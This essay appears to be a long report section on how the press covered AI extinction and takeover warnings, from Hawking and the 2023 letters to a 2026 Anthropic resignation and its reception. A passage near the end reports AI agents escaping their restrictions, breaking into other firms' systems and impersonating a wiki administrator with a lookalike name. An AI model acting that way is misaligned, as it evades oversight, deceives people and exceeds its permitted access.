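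City A.M. then opened its report of the interview, *Stephen Hawking*, with a "robot revolution" that could end humanity, although Hawking mentions neither robots nor a revolution in the quoted remarks.

Hawking objected to such coverage the following year, when he answered questions from Reddit users. A teacher complained to him that students kept bringing up *The Terminator* and that the media presented his views as a belief in "evil AI". In his reply, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Hawking agreed that the media "often misrepresent what is actually said" and explained that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone building a hydroelectric dam, who may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. He also advised people not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

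This correction does not make Hawking's warning any milder, since an AI could kill people without meaning them harm. But it does change what a worried reader should want. Someone who fears a robot revolt might want to keep weapons away from robots, whereas Hawking wanted research into giving AI the right goals.

### Fame and expertise

Hawking was an authority on black holes, and Musk ran a car company and a rocket company. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls such people "expanding experts", meaning people with undeniable expertise in their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos followed their statements through the press from 2014 to 2018, traced the statements' impact on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were mostly missing from the debate.

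That criticism became much weaker in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's top prize for their work on AI, began giving similar warnings. However, expertise in AI covers only part of the question, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Someone who has spent decades building neural networks should be good at judging what they can do and how they fail, but the risk also depends on how people behave, including whether companies would notice a dangerous system in time and whether governments would stop them.

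Prominent experts may also be atypical. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios drawn from a set of 71, and on average the experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. This suggests that when a journalist quotes an eminent expert such as Hinton, his views may not be representative of the field. It doesn't show that most experts dismiss a takeover, because few of the scenarios resemble extinction (one is "AI considers humans as a threat").

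Hawking's caution about dates, at least, was close to mainstream opinion. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with Musk's and Hawking's comments and cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The scientists strongly expected machines to match a typical human at most professions sometime this century, but thought it very hard to predict when.

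*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) is the most direct study of how these warnings affected the public. Neri and Cozman collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and used the social amplification model to identify when people began to associate AI with risk and which risk they had in mind. It was mostly existential risk, which became a popular topic after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attribute this to experts who took public positions, and conclude that experts, "instead of actual disasters", had so far driven the perception of AI risk. They also describe ripple effects of the kind that Kasperson and colleagues predicted, including new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative.

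The timing fits, since Musk spoke in October 2014 and Hawking in December. But Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also came out that year, and Twitter users are not representative of the public. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the perception spread would take a further study of who passed it to whom. The result was also somewhat inevitable, because AI has never taken over the world and the idea could hardly have entered public debate through an incident. It seems more informative that real failures did not come to define AI risk. Automated trading had contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but the crash apparently influenced that debate less than Musk's remark about a demon. The "experts" who drove the change also became prominent on this subject in a quarter when the most famous warnings came from Hawking, a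 physicist, and Musk, the head of a car company, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

### The pause letter

An open letter gives a reporter dozens of famous names and a document to quote. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The institute also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

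Takeover was only part of the letter's case. Its four questions to readers are about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation.

One British newspaper's headline said that Musk had signed a letter demanding a pause in AI research. The headline mentioned the most famous name and the most dramatic demand, but left out that the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and everything that was supposed to happen during it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, said in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that there was "a lot of misunderstanding" and that some people thought the letter banned AI research.

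Readers could also easily misunderstand what a signature meant. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories asking why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. One signatory, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

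They signed anyway because they wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, called it the only way to get the coverage and official interest that followed. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may be unusually keen to explain their reservations. Even so, the number of signatories is not a count of people who expected AI to destroy humanity.

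Struckman and Kupiec found that the press had paid almost no attention to most of the signatories, and that the public was aware of only a few, such as Musk and the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The signatures of hundreds of researchers made the letter credible, but the opinions of a few well-known signatories were taken to represent the rest.

The number of people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's page lists 31,810. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter leaked before its planned release and some people were "incorrectly and maliciously" added to the list.

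### Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton was leaving Google, under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". The warning was highly newsworthy because Hinton had the relevant expertise, his nickname conveyed it to readers who had never heard of him, and this time there was an event to report. His departure also resembled the resignations "in conscience" that Kasperson and colleagues had listed as especially alarming to the public.

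Hinton objected to that reading the same day. He wrote on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google, but that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Ball gives Hinton's reason correctly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay in *Prospect*. The headline was accurate too, but a reader who sees "leaves" next to "warns" will naturally assume that he had seen something terrible inside Google. The headline also left out what the article called his immediate concern, a flood of fake pictures, videos and text that would leave people unable to tell what was true.

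### A single sentence about extinction

Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

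The statement was deliberately short. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a short statement could unite experts who disagreed about the specifics. The Future of Life Institute had published several paragraphs in March, and critics and even signatories had found plenty to dispute. A single sentence with no probability, date or mechanism gave them much less to argue with. Journalists also had almost nothing to cut from it, so they changed the wording.

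Many headlines compared the sizes of the risks, although the signatories had compared priorities. Engadget's headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The syndicated article *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* said that AI could be as likely to end up "killing off humankind" as a nuclear war or a pandemic like COVID. Someone could have signed the statement while believing that AI was much more or much less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

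This change began with the Center for AI Safety, not the newspapers. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". In the story about Facebook's chatbots, too, the first embellishment came from the organisation that had the original text.

News outlets also had to choose whom to credit with the statement. The press release put the scientists first. Engadget credited "industry leaders", and DW credited executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A company head's warning about the company's own product is more surprising than a professor's warning, so the choice makes sense as news. But it encouraged the suspicion that the statement was the industry's project. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, attributed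 it to "a powerful group of AI technologists" and argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

DW did mention the preamble, which is more than twice as long as the statement and acknowledges "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI".

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this one 30 words long. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". A preamble listed concerns including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and possible human extinction.

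The institute had recruited signatories from well beyond computer science. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but so did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the musician will.i.am and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Tegmark told the Associated Press that the debate used to be "the nerds versus the nerds". The range of signatories is evidence of wide political appeal, which is relevant to a demand for public consent. But signatures from people without expertise in AI are not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

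Two headlines about the call for a ban on superintelligence put Prince Harry first. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names a Nobel laureate second. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report published by *Fortune*, names no AI researcher in its headline, which ends with a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world". The signatories had not predicted that it would. The preamble to their statement listed "potential human extinction" last, and it was the most extreme item on the list.

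Most of the nuance lost this time was in the conditions for lifting the prohibition. Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* opened with a call for "an end to the development" of AI that can outsmart humans and gave the conditions in the next paragraph. O'Brien did better, printing the whole statement under a subheading about the conditions and quoting Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell has a point, but "ban" was an understandable word for headline writers to use when the organisers had written "prohibition". Scientists also seem far enough from consensus on this subject that the proposal may differ little from a ban in practice.

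### Coverage before and after

These examples show how outlets reported a warning, but not whether it changed AI coverage in general. Nobody seems to have measured coverage immediately before and after any of the statements. The closest studies compare news from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) uses frame semantics, which sorts words by the kind of situation they bring to mind. These "frames" are narrower than Entman's. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of the "Warning" frame rose to as much as three times its earlier level. The share of "Risky situation", a frame that words such as "risk" and "harm" can trigger, rose to as much as 1.87 times. References to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no explanation of what they were also became more common. This is roughly what one would expect if journalists were repeating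 short, unspecific warnings, but also if a new product had made people nervous.

*Perception Gaps* describes another comparison, in which Sanguinetti and Palomo applied an "AI anxiety index" to newspaper headlines and found more coverage and more negative sentiment after the launch.

Sweden is a partial counterexample. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which only 74 were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, companies 15 and politicians 14, which supports their view that professors rather than political parties led the debate. Three readers then classified the main risk in each argument. Swedes had heard many warnings about extinction, including from Tegmark, who is Swedish, but the subject did not take over the opinion pages after the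 spring of 2023. The trend from 2022 onwards was towards concrete short-term risks. The sample is small, however, and covers opinion pieces rather than news.

A better test would count articles about takeover and about other AI risks each day for some weeks before and after a statement. Even then, the statement's effect would be hard to isolate, because organisers don't choose their dates at random. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Xian and colleagues in which coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. The pause letter appeared when newsrooms were already covering GPT-4 heavily, and some of the coverage that followed would have happened without the letter.

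### Are the warnings advertising?

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, many people suspect a sales pitch. That suspicion became strong again in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock-market listings that could value them at around a trillion dollars, and companies worth that much need to be selling something enormously powerful. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle work emails. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to, so the argument does not depend on anyone lying.

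Ball is more concerned with authority. Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists therefore assume the people making AI must know best. Ball thinks the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, and wants critics to challenge the whole framing instead of arguing about percentages. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) more bluntly calls apocalyptic claims "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation.

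Warnings about extinction do not obviously help AI companies sell their products, though. Tenbarge heard from many readers who could not see why an industry would benefit from saying it might end humanity. Serazio's own research also suggests that companies sell AI differently. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of empowerment and efficiency. In paid advertising, companies apparently prefer to promise everyday help, such as with a book club. The warnings might still impress investors, who care more about how powerful the technology could become, but that claim needs evidence.

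The best reply to the charge is that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Volunteers who helped to organise the extinction statement wrote in Time that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Hawking had no AI company, and Bostrom was worrying about superintelligence long before anyone could make money from a chatbot. Academics can gain grants and attention from a frightening subject, but they are unlikely to have been marketing a product that did not yet exist. This is a good answer to the claim that the industry made up the danger, but it does not answer Serazio, because a company can profit from a fear that it did not invent.

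Some people who warn about AI have also given up jobs at AI companies, as Hinton did at Google and Coxon did at Anthropic. This is decent evidence of sincerity, although the size of the sacrifice varies. Hinton was 75 and near the end of a celebrated career, and a departing employee may keep shares that rise with the company's value. Musk, by contrast, may have stood to gain from his warning. O'Brien notes that while Musk was the pause letter's most prominent signatory, he was quietly founding an AI company to compete with the ones he wanted to pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, an early criticism on spinellis.gr, had already pointed out that a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would give OpenAI's rivals time to catch up.

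The third reply is that warnings invite regulation, which companies usually dislike. This seems the weakest of the three. Large companies may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and executives seem more willing to sign warnings that don't constrain them. Several signed the May 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing. None of the major companies heeded the call for a pause. In 2025 Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers about the proposed prohibition and did not expect them to sign. A cynic would predict this pattern. But Tegmark, who is no defender of the industry, thinks the companies are stuck in a race that none of them can leave on its own, and a frightened executive in that position would behave in much the same way.

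Better evidence of executives' sincerity would come from what they say in private. According to HOLO, the 2023 statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. That is some evidence that they were sincere, since private remarks do not promote a company to the public. Internal emails and board minutes would be more reliable than recollections. Researchers could also check whether executives' warnings cluster around fundraising, and whether their lobbyists oppose the rules the executives publicly request. The most persuasive evidence would be a company accepting a binding limit that hurt it but not its rivals. Polls on whether people believe AI leaders cannot settle whether those leaders are sincere, because the public has no special knowledge of their motives.

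Researchers could test whether the warnings work as advertising by showing some investors an executive's extinction warning and others a bland statement from the same person, then asking both groups what the company is worth.

Sincerity and self-interest probably go together more in the AI industry than in most others. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to start an AI company, attract investors who agree with them, and be frightened of what they are building.

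The motives of prominent people who issue warnings are also a poor guide to whether they are right. O'Brien's report on the 2025 statement includes an example of hype. Mathematicians had just ridiculed OpenAI because one of its researchers announced that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had actually found existing solutions online. OpenAI would have had just as much to gain from the announcement if it had been true.

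## The September 2026 wave of extinction warnings

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon announced on X (formerly Twitter) that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27 and little known outside the AI industry, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He wrote that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused them of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

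The rest of the seven-post thread was more specific. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, highlights Coxon's claim that executives choose their words to seem sensible in public but "express fear privately". This claim was potentially the most informative in the thread, but Coxon named no executives and published no messages.

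His most quoted line was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about what those people believe, which they could confirm or deny.

### The first week

Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal*, which published the story 18 minutes before his first post.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in the posts' ID numbers on X. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to".

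The number was not new, since Hinton had already put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Hinton had left Google before he spoke out, whereas Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for work on the problem he described as unsolved. Two of his colleagues, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, also backed Coxon, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

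The Associated Press sent out its report on Wednesday 9 September, and MPR News ran it under a sober headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune's version the next day, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), has a headline about what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic only that summer. Accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, though four months doesn't fit the July start date that paddo also gives.

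Politicians quickly joined in. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, endorsed Coxon's concerns on Wednesday. By Thursday the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon began a round of interviews on the day he posted. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. A friend on an arts desk asked Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". By Saturday the media were also covering the public's fear, as in the Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026).

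Anthropic officially responded with a statement to CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and wanted Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Coxon had objected to private companies making this decision by themselves, so Amodei conceded less than his CNN remark implied.

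OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own concerns that week and called for "extreme caution". Sam Altman, its chief executive, then told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not seek a stock-market listing in 2026 because of safety concerns, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*. That decision would be hard to explain if the warnings were meant as advertising.

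President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on Monday 14 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He soon softened his position. According to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced an AI task force on 4 October, and by early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

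Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. He had written "within the next decade", meaning by about 2036, but paddo's summary turns this into "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger said the risk was more than 10%, may not think it is evenly spread, and gave no figure for 2030. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic had no plan and was not on the way to finding one, leaving out Hubinger's "yet" and "clearly".

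### What the view count measures

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and it can count the same person more than once. It does not publish the number of people who saw a post.

The first post's view count rose very fast and then almost stopped. Forlini reported more than 150 million views on Thursday afternoon, less than two days after Coxon posted. A copy of the post in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) shows 167 million views on Saturday, and another in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows 169 million the following Tuesday.

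| Post | Views | When counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | September 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million | after 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | over 150 million | 10 September | Forlini |
| | 167 million | 12 September | Geudens |
| | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |
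| | 169 million | 15 September | Osterhout |

Leike had led safety research at OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma had worked on Anthropic's safeguards and warned that "the world is in peril". Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's, and about 150 times as many as Sharma's had after a similar time online.

Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its million views, or five per thousand, compared with 164,000 for 169 million, or about one per thousand, for Coxon's. A plausible explanation is that Sharma's post circulated mainly among people who already cared about the subject, while X showed Coxon's to many people who scrolled past it. Both of Sharma's figures are rough, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

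The view counts show that something very unusual happened on X, but they don't record whether people read past the first line, believed what they read or felt afraid. They also miss everyone who heard about Coxon on television or from a relative. Finding out how many people were frightened takes polls, and pollsters ran several that month.

### Why it spread so far

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements with much the same message, some from far more eminent people, so the message alone can't explain the reach of the September 2026 warnings.

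paddo's explanation is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. Earlier resignations had met with silence from the company, but this time "the building answered, and it agreed". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion start to voice it once they see others doing so. The timing fits, because Hubinger replied while the thread was still new. But more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That was confirmation from insiders on a much larger scale, and it had nothing like the same effect. Popularity may also have brought the confirmation, since people are more likely to comment on a post that everyone they know is reading. Hourly view counts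 would help here, because a jump straight after Hubinger's reply would support paddo.

Briefing the press in advance must have helped. Newsrooms treat an exclusive in a major newspaper as a sign that a story is worth covering. Three accounts that post about AI policy had also shared the thread within 15 minutes. But the news of Hinton's departure in 2023 also broke in a major newspaper, so briefing the press doesn't normally produce 150 million views in two days.

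The summer's news had probably changed how people heard such a warning. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the main events. They campaign against superintelligence, but others report the same incidents. AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, and in July they broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and an outside investigation in August found that it was worse than the company had first implied. Then, a few days before Coxon resigned, news came out that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message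 board. According to Moody (2026) on the site Techdirt, they impersonated one of its administrators by registering an almost identical name containing a Cyrillic letter.

This is the most convincing explanation. Sharma gave a similar warning about the same company in February, before any of this happened, and got about a million views. The July letter is harder to explain this way because it came after OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, although the worst details emerged later. Kasperson and colleagues would also have expected a resignation to alarm people more when it follows accidents, because it looks like proof that nobody is in control.

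Lambert also mentions OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published it on the day Coxon resigned, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Coxon's claim that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight" must have sounded less far-fetched to anyone who had just read the news. But few people are interested in fluid equations, and nobody seems to have asked how many of those who saw his post had read about the solution.

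American midterm elections were eight weeks away, which gave politicians a reason to take up any issue that voters had suddenly noticed. Lambert suspects that some took up this one only because it was popular. That may explain why Congress responded so quickly, but it doesn't explain the view count well, since the count had passed 100 million overnight, before most politicians had reacted. British politicians, who had no midterms to fight, also reacted.

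Luck probably also played a part. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which thousands of people could download unknown songs in eight separate online markets. When people could see what others in their market had downloaded, different songs became hits in different markets. A post on X spreads in a similar way, because each share makes the next more likely. Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew how far this one would spread.

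All these conditions were present in the same week, so this case alone cannot show which of them mattered. Commentators also chose to explain this resignation because it had spread, and almost any popular post has some unusual features that look like causes afterwards. To test these explanations properly, researchers would need to compare many resignations and warnings, including forgotten ones, and check whether those with inside confirmation or an advance briefing got more attention. To find out whether the coverage also made people more afraid, they would need to know what the same people thought before 8 September.

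### Claims of an organised campaign

Doubts about the story appeared almost at once. By Thursday the conservative site Townhall had published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which said the story had become "a lot more complicated". A day later, *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) argued that someone had orchestrated the launch of an anti-AI narrative. Thorne places it in a series of supposedly manufactured panics that includes climate change and COVID. This doesn't support the argument, because a theory that explains every public worry in the same way can't be used to distinguish staged worries from spontaneous ones.

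Suspicion also came from outside the political right and the AI industry's friends. Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and longstanding critic of the movement concerned with extinction from AI, refers in *AI Safety, Explained* to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation.

The most detailed version comes from Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel says that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from funds linked to effective altruism. The movement tries to do the most good per dollar, and part of it regards AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future. Coxon also received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from one of the movement's main donors, according to a think tank's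 reading of a foundation's filings. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seem to be public. He also says that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

On 24 September, the online publication Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public-relations firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, co-author of a bestselling book on extinction from AI, timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

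The exclusive, its timing and the round of interviews are well documented. Accounts of the public-relations firm's role rest on anonymous sources. Lambert guesses that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plans that morning and asked them to spread the word. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which could have been planned or a coincidence. None of the accusers has produced evidence that anybody paid Coxon to resign or told him what to believe. Lambert's description of the events as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign seems about right.

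Coordination would be weak evidence about whether Coxon meant it, since a person who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also plan to reach as many people as possible. The money he gave up is better evidence. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This is his own account, and he may have a career in advocacy ahead of him, but giving up Anthropic stock in 2026 probably cost him a lot.

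The accusations could still affect how much weight Coxon's testimony deserves. Many readers took him for an ordinary engineer who had been frightened by what he saw at work. If he was already worried in 2021, the public can learn less from his resignation about what happens inside the companies, because he might have reached the same conclusion whatever he found there. If he did use a public-relations firm after denying it, people have some reason to be careful with his other statements. Hubinger's agreement only partly makes up for this. He wasn't a neutral witness either, since people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment research.

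Whether AI might kill everyone is a separate question from who arranged the interviews about it. Some carefully planned announcements are true, including some from drug companies and public health agencies.

### The sceptical coverage

Forlini complained on Thursday that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". This is a fair criticism of Coxon's claims about negligence. Forlini also complained that Coxon had no answer to what anyone should do, but Coxon had floated a temporary ban.

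Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the title from a phrase of Marks's and tried to work out what it meant. Benthall starts from a standard way of breaking down a risk:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

Here $H$ is the probability of the hazard, $E$ is the value of what is exposed to it, and $V$ is how vulnerable that is. For a flood, $H$ would be the chance of the river rising, $E$ the value of the houses beside it, and $V$ the share of that value the water would destroy. In the extinction warnings, $E$ is clear and enormous because it covers every human life from then on. The hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague for such a large claim. Hubinger's 10% has the same weakness. It is a figure for the final outcome, with no separate estimates for the steps leading to it, so it is hard for anyone to say which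 step they disagree with.

Coxon's fear depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating. Lambert disputes this step, arguing that it underrates the human bottlenecks in building models and deciding how to use a company's resources. He thinks today's systems are superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but still weak at intuition and creativity, so they will speed up some kinds of research much more than others. He considers complete extinction so unlikely that "it isn't worth discussing", but takes seriously the chance of AI-assisted biological attacks or attacks on infrastructure. He also says that the people who disagree with him have repeatedly been right about AI's progress.

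Other sceptics were more interested in the panic. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) opens with the author confessing to a prank played as a first-year student. The author and some friends ran into a crowded computer room and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and the pranksters could not calm them down again. The story illustrates Weinberg's point about unscaring people well, but the comparison with Coxon has an obvious flaw, because the pranksters knew that there was no virus.

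*Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous". *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) attacked the press for a week of "foamy, hysterical froth" and argued that it hid the more ordinary damage done by companies and failing regulators. But Bode also wrote that Coxon expected software to "gain full human-level awareness", and that Hubinger put the chance of it becoming sentient and killing everyone at 10%. Neither man's quoted posts mention awareness or sentience, and an AI would not need either to break into a power grid. Hawking had made a similar correction in 2015, when he explained that the risk was competence, not malice.

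Sceptical articles may even have amplified the warnings. Kasperson and colleagues listed dispute among the factors that raise concern about a hazard, and every rebuttal had to begin by repeating an Anthropic researcher's view that AI might kill everyone.

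## How much news coverage is about AI takeover

Over longer periods, only a small share of AI news is about extinction, although the week after Coxon's resignation could easily have given people the impression that most of it is. The broadest count so far covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries, and about 3% of them described an existential risk. Other researchers have published much higher figures, one as high as 37%, but those include many stories that have nothing to do with takeover.

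A common impression is that much AI coverage is about takeover. *Dream machine* (2026), which is about the creative economy, describes AI coverage that "frequently leaps past practical, immediate concerns" to existential threats. Its examples are the death of art, human extinction by "killer robots" and catastrophic unemployment. Only the killer robots are a takeover story. A count of all three would be far larger than a count of takeover stories alone, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from such choices about what to count.

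### How researchers count stories

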